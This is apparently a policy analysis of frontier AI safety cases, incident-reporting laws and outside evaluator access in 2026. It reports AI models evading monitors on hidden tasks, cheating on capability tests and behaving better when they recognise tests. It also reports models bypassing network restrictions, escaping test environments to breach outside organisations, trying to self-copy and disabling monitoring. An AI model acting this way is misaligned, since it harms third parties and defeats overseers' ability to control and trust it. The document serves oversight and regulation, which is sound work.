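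With this format, a reader can see which step new evidence affects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports results from LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with step-by-step reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. The earlier Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, against the weaker monitor that Anthropic used at the time.

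Anthropic decided that its claim about covert abilities was not significantly weaker, partly because it had improved the monitor. A regulator could accept this, or could object that 22% is worse than 15% and ask for further improvements to the monitor. Either way, the discussion would be about one number and one safeguard, which is easier to settle than whether the company is careful in general.

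Safety cases can also describe risks in words that cover a wide range of probabilities. Suppose Tarn argues that its model is "very unlikely" to have dangerous hidden aims, and that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it does. If Tarn means a 1% chance of hidden aims and a 60% chance that the safeguards work, the chance of catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 4%. If Tarn gave numbers, officials would know which estimate they were accepting, even though the numbers would be guesses.

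### When a company should update its assessment

| Moment | For Tarn | What officials could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | January | Size of the run, expected abilities, planned safeguards | Anything that only tests can show |
| Before internal deployment | July | First test results, and what staff will let the model do | Problems that appear with use |
| Before release | October | The fullest test results and the safeguards for customers | Three months of internal use, and any model Tarn never releases |
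| At fixed intervals | Every three or six months | The risk from all of Tarn's models together | Anything since the last report |
| After a material change | When, say, the model gains access to training code | A prompt account of the new risk | Changes that Tarn doesn't consider material |

Developers still publish most reports when they release a model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues worry that before then, a company might use a model to automate its own research and build much stronger successors without outsiders noticing, or a few people might use such systems to gain power that nobody else could check. Neither requires a release, so a report that depends on one could come too late or never.

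By July 2026 Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5. The company publishes a system card with each release, but it has no plans to release Model 2. Outsiders learned about the model from the August Risk Report, part of a series that appears every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Reports tied to releases would have missed Model 2, but the regular report disclosed it with a delay, since it came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July.

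In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general ability index, about a month's progress, but had improved much more on a test related to replacing the company's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic built it for internal work and left out many general skills. If he is right, a regulator that watched only general scores would underestimate the models most useful for building their successors.

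A report tied to a model's release can give outsiders little notice, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach "Critical" for hacking, the highest danger level in its framework. It confirmed that level on 1 September and began the release two days later. The August warning had given outsiders almost four weeks' notice. When OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, there was no release to prompt a system card, and the public learned of the worrying internal tests from the press.

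Requiring updates after a material change would help, but a company can usually decide which changes count as material. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic wrote no new Risk Report for Opus 4.8 because the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. In July the company judged Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both comparisons are sensible, but a mistake about the first model can carry over to the rest. A model can also add risk without being more capable, for instance if it is cheap enough for many more people to use.

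Internal deployment is probably the best trigger for a full assessment, with updates at fixed intervals afterwards. Anthropic already reviews models before using them internally, so lawmakers wouldn't have to invent the procedure. A short notice would be enough before training, since there is little to assess at that point.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk changed little for most of a year. In the company's pilot report of October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, after assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic still rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and it repeated this in July for Opus 5. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August Risk Report and kept it there in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September.

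*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model did better than any earlier model on Anthropic's main alignment test. Someone comparing the two Opus cards might still conclude that Opus 5.5 was the more dangerous model. Anthropic had become less sure about all its models after disclosing in July that some had hacked other organisations. It wrote in the Mythos 5.1 card that it had raised the rating "even though we believed our arguments likely still supported a lower risk designation".

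This was candid, and raising the rating was probably right. But the rating no longer followed from the eight claims, so an official can't tell what would change it again. The July card had also described similar but milder behaviour. Opus 5 had occasionally tried to get around network restrictions, and an early version that was logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic did not think such actions reflected significant risk, but an official who read that passage would have had good reason to request the logs, whatever the overall rating.

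The ratings are also loosely worded. In its June summary for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low", but in July it said it had assessed the same model's risk as "very low".

The August report disclosed a gap in safeguards, which is more useful to a regulator than the rating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that should stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Officials could immediately ask who had access, what they asked for, and which other groups had no filters. Anthropic had published its previous Risk Report in February, during the gap. If the law had required a list of everyone using the models without filters, the company might have had to look for such gaps sooner.

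### What outsiders could not check

Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the danger threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, which the company judges by looking for a sustained doubling of its pace. In the July card, the company wrote that its internal measures showed no such doubling, but that it published little about them for competitive reasons. It also redacted many of these measures from the August report, so the public cannot check its claims about what may be its most important threshold.

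Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one output from the model). The summary doesn't give the total number of monitored completions. If Anthropic monitored a million, there were fewer than 100 such cases, but if it monitored 100 million, there could have been almost 10,000.

Anthropic's review of its security incidents has a similar problem. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office complains that Anthropic did not fully answer questions about which period, models and types of test its review of 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that the three incidents it found were the only ones. Checking a large number of runs is reassuring only if they include the runs where something was likely to go wrong.

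Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this second review, but did neither. Its reviewers could judge whether the report's argument made sense, but had no independent way to check the facts in it.

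### One test with three results

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

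In an invented example, Tarn's model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 50 hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three.

- If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 4 of 10 tasks, or 40%, so its horizon is below 50 hours.
- If Tarn leaves the cheating out, it succeeds on 4 of 7, or 57%, so the horizon is above 50 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 7 of 10, or 70%, and the horizon is higher still.

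Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first method, which counts cheating as failure, but covered under the other two. A company could defend choosing the first method in good faith, since a model that cheats hasn't done the task. But a capable model that looks for ways around the rules may need closer supervision than one that simply fails. Officials should therefore ask for the model's horizon and for details of how it cheated and how often.

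### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

Some tests stop being useful because models become too good at them. Anthropic used to give its models a set of research tasks and treat failure as evidence that they couldn't greatly speed up AI research. One task is to make code run faster. Anthropic considers a 300-fold speedup equal to about 40 hours of human work, and Opus 5 achieved a 449-fold speedup. Opus 5 passed the top human thresholds on all but two tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on the whole set and did not run it for Mythos 5.1.

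Anthropic's main evidence is now the experience of its own staff, who use the models every day and don't find them close to replacing senior researchers. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is "going on vibes". That is a little harsh, because people who work with a model for weeks may notice weaknesses that a test misses. But an official can't repeat their experience, and the staff work for the company that wants to release the model.

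Anthropic has built a new test, CoBench, from its own past engineering problems. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from before engineers solved a problem, and has to find the cause. Anthropic expects a model that could fully replace its researchers to score at least 85%. A clear figure like this is useful to a regulator, but officials would need access to very sensitive files to run the test themselves.

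Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Suppose Tarn's model breaks a rule in one in 1,000 real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. In 10,000 tests, Tarn would expect to see about one violation instead of ten. Its assessment would understate the rate by a factor of ten, even if Tarn reported every result truthfully.

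Anthropic found raised levels of awareness of being tested in Opus 5, though lower than in some other recent models. It tried to make its tests more realistic by using real company code and sessions, and concluded that the problem probably hadn't undermined its results much. In the August report, however, it listed among the limits of its argument the possibility that this awareness was more common than it believed. Researchers often detect such awareness by reading a model's reasoning, but this method may become less reliable. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which the company took as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

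A regulator can't solve this by asking for more tests of the same kind. It could instead ask companies to report how often a model appeared to recognise a test, and to compare test results with what monitoring found in real use. A large difference between the two would be a reason to distrust the tests.

### Standard formats and form-filling

The main argument for a standard format is that officials need to compare reports. If three companies scored cheating differently, the one with the most worrying model could report the shortest time horizon. Regulators also can't compare Anthropic's "low" rating with OpenAI's "Critical", since the first describes the risk that remains after safeguards and the second describes a capability. SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed the summaries of internal risk must be, so California may find it hard to compare even two reports on the same subject.

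The main objection to regular risk assessments is that companies would learn to fill in the form without properly examining the risks. This has happened in Britain with safety cases. In 2006, a Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An official inquiry found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They followed a recognised format but missed serious dangers.

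A fixed form would also go out of date, as Anthropic's old research tasks did. The company plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening, because it doubts that the results show whether the designs would work. The failed protein project was more informative than the old tasks or the DNA test, but no form written in advance would have covered it.

A reasonable compromise is to standardise the facts in each report and let the company decide how to argue that its model is safe. Every report could list the models in use, including internal ones, and who can use them without safeguards. It could also give the number of cases behind each percentage, the scoring rules, the redactions, and the changes since the last report. Tarn could then make its safety case in whatever form suited the model. An agency could revise the list every year without a new statute. If a company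 left an item blank, officials would know to ask for it first.

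## Whether incident-reporting laws would have caught the failures of 2026

In 2026, AI models from several developers broke into other organisations' systems. California's SB 53 probably didn't require reports of the three cases examined most closely below, and New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. The EU's rules and the FRONTIER Act cover more, but they still depend on a company noticing what its models have done.

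### What each law counts

The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the RAISE Act as amended by New York's *S. 8828*, the EU Code of Practice as Kodama and Chen summarise it, and the July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Same as SB 53 | Theft counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | Always |
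| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Same as SB 53 | Only if it leads to a harm the Code lists | Always, but the term has no definition |
| Model deceives its developer to get around controls | If this shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke it | Same as SB 53 | Only if it leads to a harm the Code lists | Same as SB 53 |
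| Other harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Same as SB 53 | Death; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Same as SB 53 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
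| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | Under Secretary of Commerce |

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers must report stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt. The July FRONTIER text drops that condition, and this change matters more than any of the reporting deadlines.

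Suppose a thief copies the weights of Tarn's model in August 2027, and Tarn finds out on the 3rd. Nobody is hurt, so neither state requires a report. If Tarn has signed the Code, it must tell the AI Office by 8 August. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to tell the Under Secretary by 6 August. If the thief uses the model in December for an attack that injures someone, Tarn must report the theft to both states, four months after officials could have done most to limit the damage.

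California's injury condition seems to have been added late. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes it to amendments, and a press release from Senator Wiener lists "loss of model control" among the reportable incidents without mentioning injury. SB 53's whistleblower rules use a separate definition, under which a theft of weights counts if it leads to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees get special protection, but it doesn't widen the duty to report.

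The fourth trigger in the US texts is harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. It probably applies only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or if damage exceeds a billion dollars. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) begins with recent cases such as a $25.6 million scam and the accidental deletion of a company's code, both far below that threshold. A prosecutor could argue that smaller harm also counts if the same conduct could easily have caused a catastrophe, but a developer would have a good argument that it doesn't.

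The FRONTIER Act never defines "loss of control". On a broad reading, the term covers any model that leaves the environment where its developer meant to confine it. On a narrow reading, it applies only when the developer can't stop the model, so an agent that escapes for ten minutes before an engineer shuts it down wouldn't count. Most of the bill's advantage over SB 53 depends on the broad reading.

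### Applying the laws to the incidents

The next table assumes that all four sets of rules were already in force, so its dates for the RAISE and FRONTIER Acts are hypothetical.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April |
| Company's discovery | 20 July | August | By 30 July |
| Disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Reported to the government on 10 September | 30 July |
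| SB 53 | Probably no report; otherwise by 4 August | Probably no report; otherwise by 15 September at the latest | Probably no report; otherwise 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act | Probably no report; otherwise by 23 July | Probably no report; otherwise by 3 September at the latest | Probably no report; otherwise 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| EU Code | Probably, by 25 July | Uncertain; if so, by 5 September at the latest | Probably, five days after discovery |
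| FRONTIER Act | Very probably, by 23 July | Probably, by 3 September at the latest | Uncertain; if so, 72 hours after reasonable belief |

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. That finding would be enough for the "reasonable belief" that starts the 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. The agents had left a closed test environment and attacked another company, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it still controlled them.

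The best argument that SB 53 required a report is that the agents deceived OpenAI. The law exempts only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and a test of hacking ability isn't obviously one of those. But California would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI as well as getting past a barrier, and that they did so in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

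OpenAI announced that it was responsible the day after it found out, sooner than any of the usual deadlines required. A 72-hour reporting duty would therefore not have shortened the five days in which the public knew of the attack but not its source, though better monitoring at OpenAI might have. Officials could also have helped if Hugging Face had told them what it knew on 16 July and they had asked each large developer to check its logs. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both provide a channel for reports from the public. The law firm Davis Polk advises developers to prepare for the possibility that California will hear about an incident from somebody else first.

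A deadline would have mattered more in the Australian case. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Even if OpenAI found out on 31 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired a week before the report. SB 53's 15-day deadline might not have expired at all, so California would need a shorter deadline as well as a wider definition to prevent a similar delay.

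The July FRONTIER text allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate one. If OpenAI had learned of the incident on 31 August and reported it to the Commerce Department on 10 September, its maximum fine for lateness would have been about $7 million. If it had instead learned of the incident on 1 August, the maximum would have been about $37 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 for failing to report an incident is $1 million, however long the delay.

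It is less clear whether opening the files was reportable. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have been reportable only if the agent was out of OpenAI's control, which is plausible if nobody had authorised the access. In the EU, the AI Office would have to treat the episode as a serious cybersecurity breach and accept that harm in Australia counts. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, not the separate duty on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

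Anthropic's three breaches show that reporting deadlines have little effect until a company knows about an incident. The breaches began in April, and Anthropic found them in a review of old test runs that it made public on 30 July, so up to three months could have passed without breaking any of the deadlines in the table. A FRONTIER report would have been due before the public announcement if Anthropic had learned enough before 27 July. The EU's five-day deadline would have passed by then only if Anthropic had known before 25 July.

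According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic could argue that it never lost control of a model, because its models followed the test instructions and the breaches happened only because its staff had mistakenly left real systems within reach. The Code covers such a case better, because the seriousness of a cybersecurity breach doesn't depend on whether the model or an engineer was at fault.

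Whether a reporting law would have covered the breaches involving Meta's and Google's models depends on who was running the model and when its developer found out. If a developer's own test agent escaped, the case resembles the attack on Hugging Face, and the FRONTIER Act would probably require a report within 72 hours of the developer realising it. If a customer or a criminal directed the model, the incident may not count as a loss of control, because the developer may never have had control, especially if anyone could download the model's weights. SB 53 would probably not require a report in either case unless someone was hurt or the model had deceived its developer.

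In Europe, the Code's five-day deadline would apply to Google but not to Meta, which didn't sign it. Meta would only have to meet the AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay", quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Meta could argue about how many days that allows.

The EU's AI Act may not have required reports on some of these incidents if its disputed exemption for pre-release research applies. In July, the Commission also could not yet fine anyone for reporting late.

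### Telling the victims

None of these reporting rules requires a developer to notify an organisation its model has attacked. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would send its report on the Medicare files to the Under Secretary in Washington, who would have no stated duty to pass it on to Australia. SB 53 doesn't mention victims either.

Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to notify the people affected, which it can do only if it knows about the breach. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but a smaller company might not, and the developer's logs could be the only clear record of what the model took. A victim that learns of a breach three months late loses three months in which it could have changed its passwords and checked for anything the model left behind.

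A duty to notify victims would be easy to add. A developer could have 72 hours to notify an affected organisation after identifying it, unless the police ask for a delay. The EU is closest to this, because reports under the Code must already name the affected parties, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The AI Office could use those reports to check that someone had notified the parties named.

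### Near misses

Suppose one of Tarn's agents tries to copy itself to an outside server, and an engineer happens to notice and blocks the connection. Nobody is hurt, no data leaks, and Tarn arguably never loses control. Tarn would probably not have to report this under any of the four sets of rules, although a competitor with the same flaw might miss such an attempt and would want to know about it.

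The AI Incident Reporting Act would come closer to covering near misses because it includes dangerous capabilities as well as accidents and security breaches. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts, partly to avoid unnecessary burdens. The department would have to send the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

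The aviation industry learned the value of reporting near misses from a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had an internal reporting scheme and warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. NASA's confidential reporting system, which began in 1976, covers the whole industry.

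The Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 00-46 protects pilots from penalties for unintentional violations they report within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. NASA removes pilots' names before it shares the reports.

A similar channel for AI could take the blocked copying attempt from Tarn, remove the company's name and warn other developers. It should exclude any incident in which a model reached an outside organisation. Otherwise a company could escape the consequences of an attack by filing a form within ten days. Anonymity may also be harder to preserve than in aviation, where airlines fly similar aircraft to the same airports. So few companies build frontier models that competitors might guess which one had filed the report.

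### Too many reports, or too little looking

A broad definition of an incident could overwhelm the people who have to read the reports. The July FRONTIER text requires the Under Secretary to review every incident report from a developer, and it would count any unauthorised access to weights as an incident. If a misconfigured folder let one Tarn engineer open a weights file without permission, Tarn would have to file a federal report within 72 hours, even if the engineer closed the file at once.

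California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges at least 80 losses of control. If five developers each reported that many a year, the Under Secretary would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week, which a small team could manage. But if each attempt to get around a restriction counted, a single widely used model might produce thousands of reports. A sensible rule would require an individual report each time a model gets out and a periodic count of failed attempts.

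Short reports would also help. SB 53 requires only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. The Code requires much more, including the cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures, but it allows a company to start with an initial report if it then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. That seems better than California's rule, under which a developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but doesn't have to.

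Developers worry about having to report the same event to several governments. SB 53 partly deals with this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule. New York can do the same, but developers must send its office a copy of each federal report. Tarn could then write one report on an American incident if Congress passed a suitable law.

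A harder problem is that a company that looks carefully will find more incidents. If Tarn checks every test run and reports 30 escapes while a careless competitor checks a tenth of its runs and reports three, Tarn will appear to have the more dangerous models. It may also have created evidence against itself. OpenAI disclosed the cases that California is now using against it in court. Bonta may be right to use them, but doing so could make other companies more reluctant to disclose incidents.

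According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, although the law firm doubts whether this principle will hold in practice. Full immunity would go too far when a model has harmed someone outside the company. A more limited protection could stop officials from treating a timely report as proof of a violation, while leaving them free to act on the underlying conduct.

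Under the FRONTIER Act's "reasonable belief" standard, a company couldn't delay its report by putting off a formal finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office shows that the bill's predecessor allowed 15 days, which its sponsors have since cut to 72 hours. But the 72 hours start only when the company learns of a possible incident, which may never happen if it doesn't look for them.

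The Code partly corrects this. The Future of Life Institute explains that signatories must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of trouble, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report it. That would help with incidents that someone else has already noticed, but a company has to search its own logs to find the rest. OpenAI's proposal that California require monitoring during training and testing would probably have done more to uncover Anthropic's April breaches than cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three.

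## What access evaluators need and whether they get it

An outside evaluator might find what a company missed by not searching its own logs, provided the company shares those logs. Evaluators who can only send a model questions learn much less than those who can switch off its safeguards, train it further or read the company's records. In 2026 a few evaluators got fairly deep access to some of the strongest models. Nearly all of this access depended on the developers' consent, and in September a request from the White House interrupted British testing.

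### From an ordinary account to the company's files

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether Tarn's new model could help someone break into a computer network. With an ordinary account, the evaluator can send requests and read the answers. If the model writes working attack software, the danger is real, but if it doesn't, the evaluator has shown very little, because a differently worded request might have worked.

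The argument that a serious audit needs more than "black-box" access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). An auditor with black-box access can query a system and see its outputs but nothing else, and so can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can also change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying fault.

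With an early version of the model, the evaluator could run the same tests in September, leaving Tarn time to fix faults before the October release. If Tarn supplied several versions, the evaluator could also see whether later training had removed a problem. But Tarn may change the model after the tests, so someone has to check that the results still apply to the version customers get.

The evaluator learns more about the model itself if Tarn switches off the safeguards. Suppose the model completes none of 100 hacking tasks with its filters on and 60 with them off. The public's protection then depends almost entirely on the filters, and the evaluator would know to spend its remaining time attacking them. The result also shows how much damage a thief could do with stolen weights, which come without filters.

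To understand the 40 failures, the evaluator needs the model's reasoning traces, the notes it writes while working on a task. The traces might show that the model couldn't find a way in, or that it recognised a test and failed on purpose. They are useful evidence but not proof, because the reasoning a model writes down often doesn't match how it reached its answer.

Further training can bring out abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. If a little training raised Tarn's model from 60 tasks to 80, the first result understated the danger.

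An evaluator with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. It can also study the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who only asks questions can only collect examples of flattery. If the auditor could show that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt to their politics. These methods are still imperfect.

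Weights are also among Tarn's most valuable secrets, but the evaluator doesn't need its own copy. It could send its tests to run on Tarn's servers, or work in a secure room at Tarn's offices.

None of these tests would reveal that Tarn's coding agent switched off a monitoring tool in August, because they measure only what a model can do. To discover that, the evaluator needs the logs of internal use. Computing records might reveal a training run that Tarn hadn't mentioned, and interviews with staff might show that managers had ignored a warning. A company can share such material without giving access to the weights, as Anthropic did when METR reviewed its risk reports.

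*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for simpler access. It treats black-box access as the necessary minimum because the results reflect how a system would behave in practice, and it points out that deeper access carries more risk. This is a good argument for testing what customers will use, but it is less persuasive for a model that only employees use or for an attacker who gets past the filters.

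### How much an audit can promise

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to rely on an audit. The table applies them to Tarn.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could find | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months with one system, including early versions, reasoning traces and filters off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Models Tarn hasn't disclosed; gaps between its documents and its practice | $300,000–600,000 |
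| 2. Moderate | At least several months, with samples of logs, incident records and staff interviews | Careless practices and selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years, with the weights of every model and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
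| 4. Very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at the first level and could reach the second by mid-2026. They thought the other two needed more research. They recommended the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

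A first-level audit would probably miss Tarn's August episode. A second-level audit would find it only if the sampled logs included the right day. An auditor who assesses one model correctly can also misjudge the company. In the summer of 2026, someone who examined only Anthropic's released models would have learned nothing about Model 2, the company's stronger internal model.

Money isn't the main obstacle for the largest developers. If Tarn's training run cost $140 million in computing, a million-dollar audit would add less than 1% to that. Some of these proposals come from people who work for organisations that evaluate models and could benefit from more auditing, though they openly say what the cheaper audits would miss.

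Even with complete access, evaluators couldn't predict everything from their tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results are informative about settings the evaluators didn't test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### UK AISI's access without a statute

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). It relies on voluntary agreements with companies to test models before release. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

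This access gave the British government an early warning. In April, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos was much better at hacking than any model it had tested, and the government told business leaders this in an open letter the week after Anthropic announced the model. Access also let the institute compare different companies' models on the same tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later averaged 71.4% on its expert-level hacking tasks, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts.

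Repeated access lets officials measure whether safeguards are improving. Britain's science department (DSIT) reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

AISI says that, as a "trusted testing partner", it can also switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. It tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations with OpenAI's hacking filters off. AISI (2026) reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

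The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, so an evaluator with an ordinary account would probably not have seen this behaviour. For the same reason, the 29.2% figure is weak evidence of how often customers would encounter it.

In July the institute also described its attacks on the monitors that frontier developers use internally. Of its published work, this is the closest to a test that might show whether Tarn could catch an agent tampering with its monitoring.

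But deep access makes the tests more dangerous. On 28 July UK AISI was running a hacking test with filters off and a live internet connection. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these cases and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. Testing only the public versions would have been less risky, but the evaluator would have learned less about what the models can do.

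### Refusals, short windows and permission to publish

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving UK AISI access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. According to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic said no organisation outside the United States had access.

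On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official who called it "our policy with every new frontier model". But UK AISI had tested Astra before its release that month, so either US agencies had reviewed Astra first or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

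*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the White House had reversed its decision by 11 October. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, so it is unclear whether the institute ever got access to Mythos 5.1. When asked how secure the access was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express).

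Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. An interruption that long would have taken up most of the time METR had to evaluate OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025. METR received an early version of the model only three weeks before release and called the resulting evaluation preliminary.

Private evaluators also depend on developers for permission to publish. When METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its August 2026 risk report but did not. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

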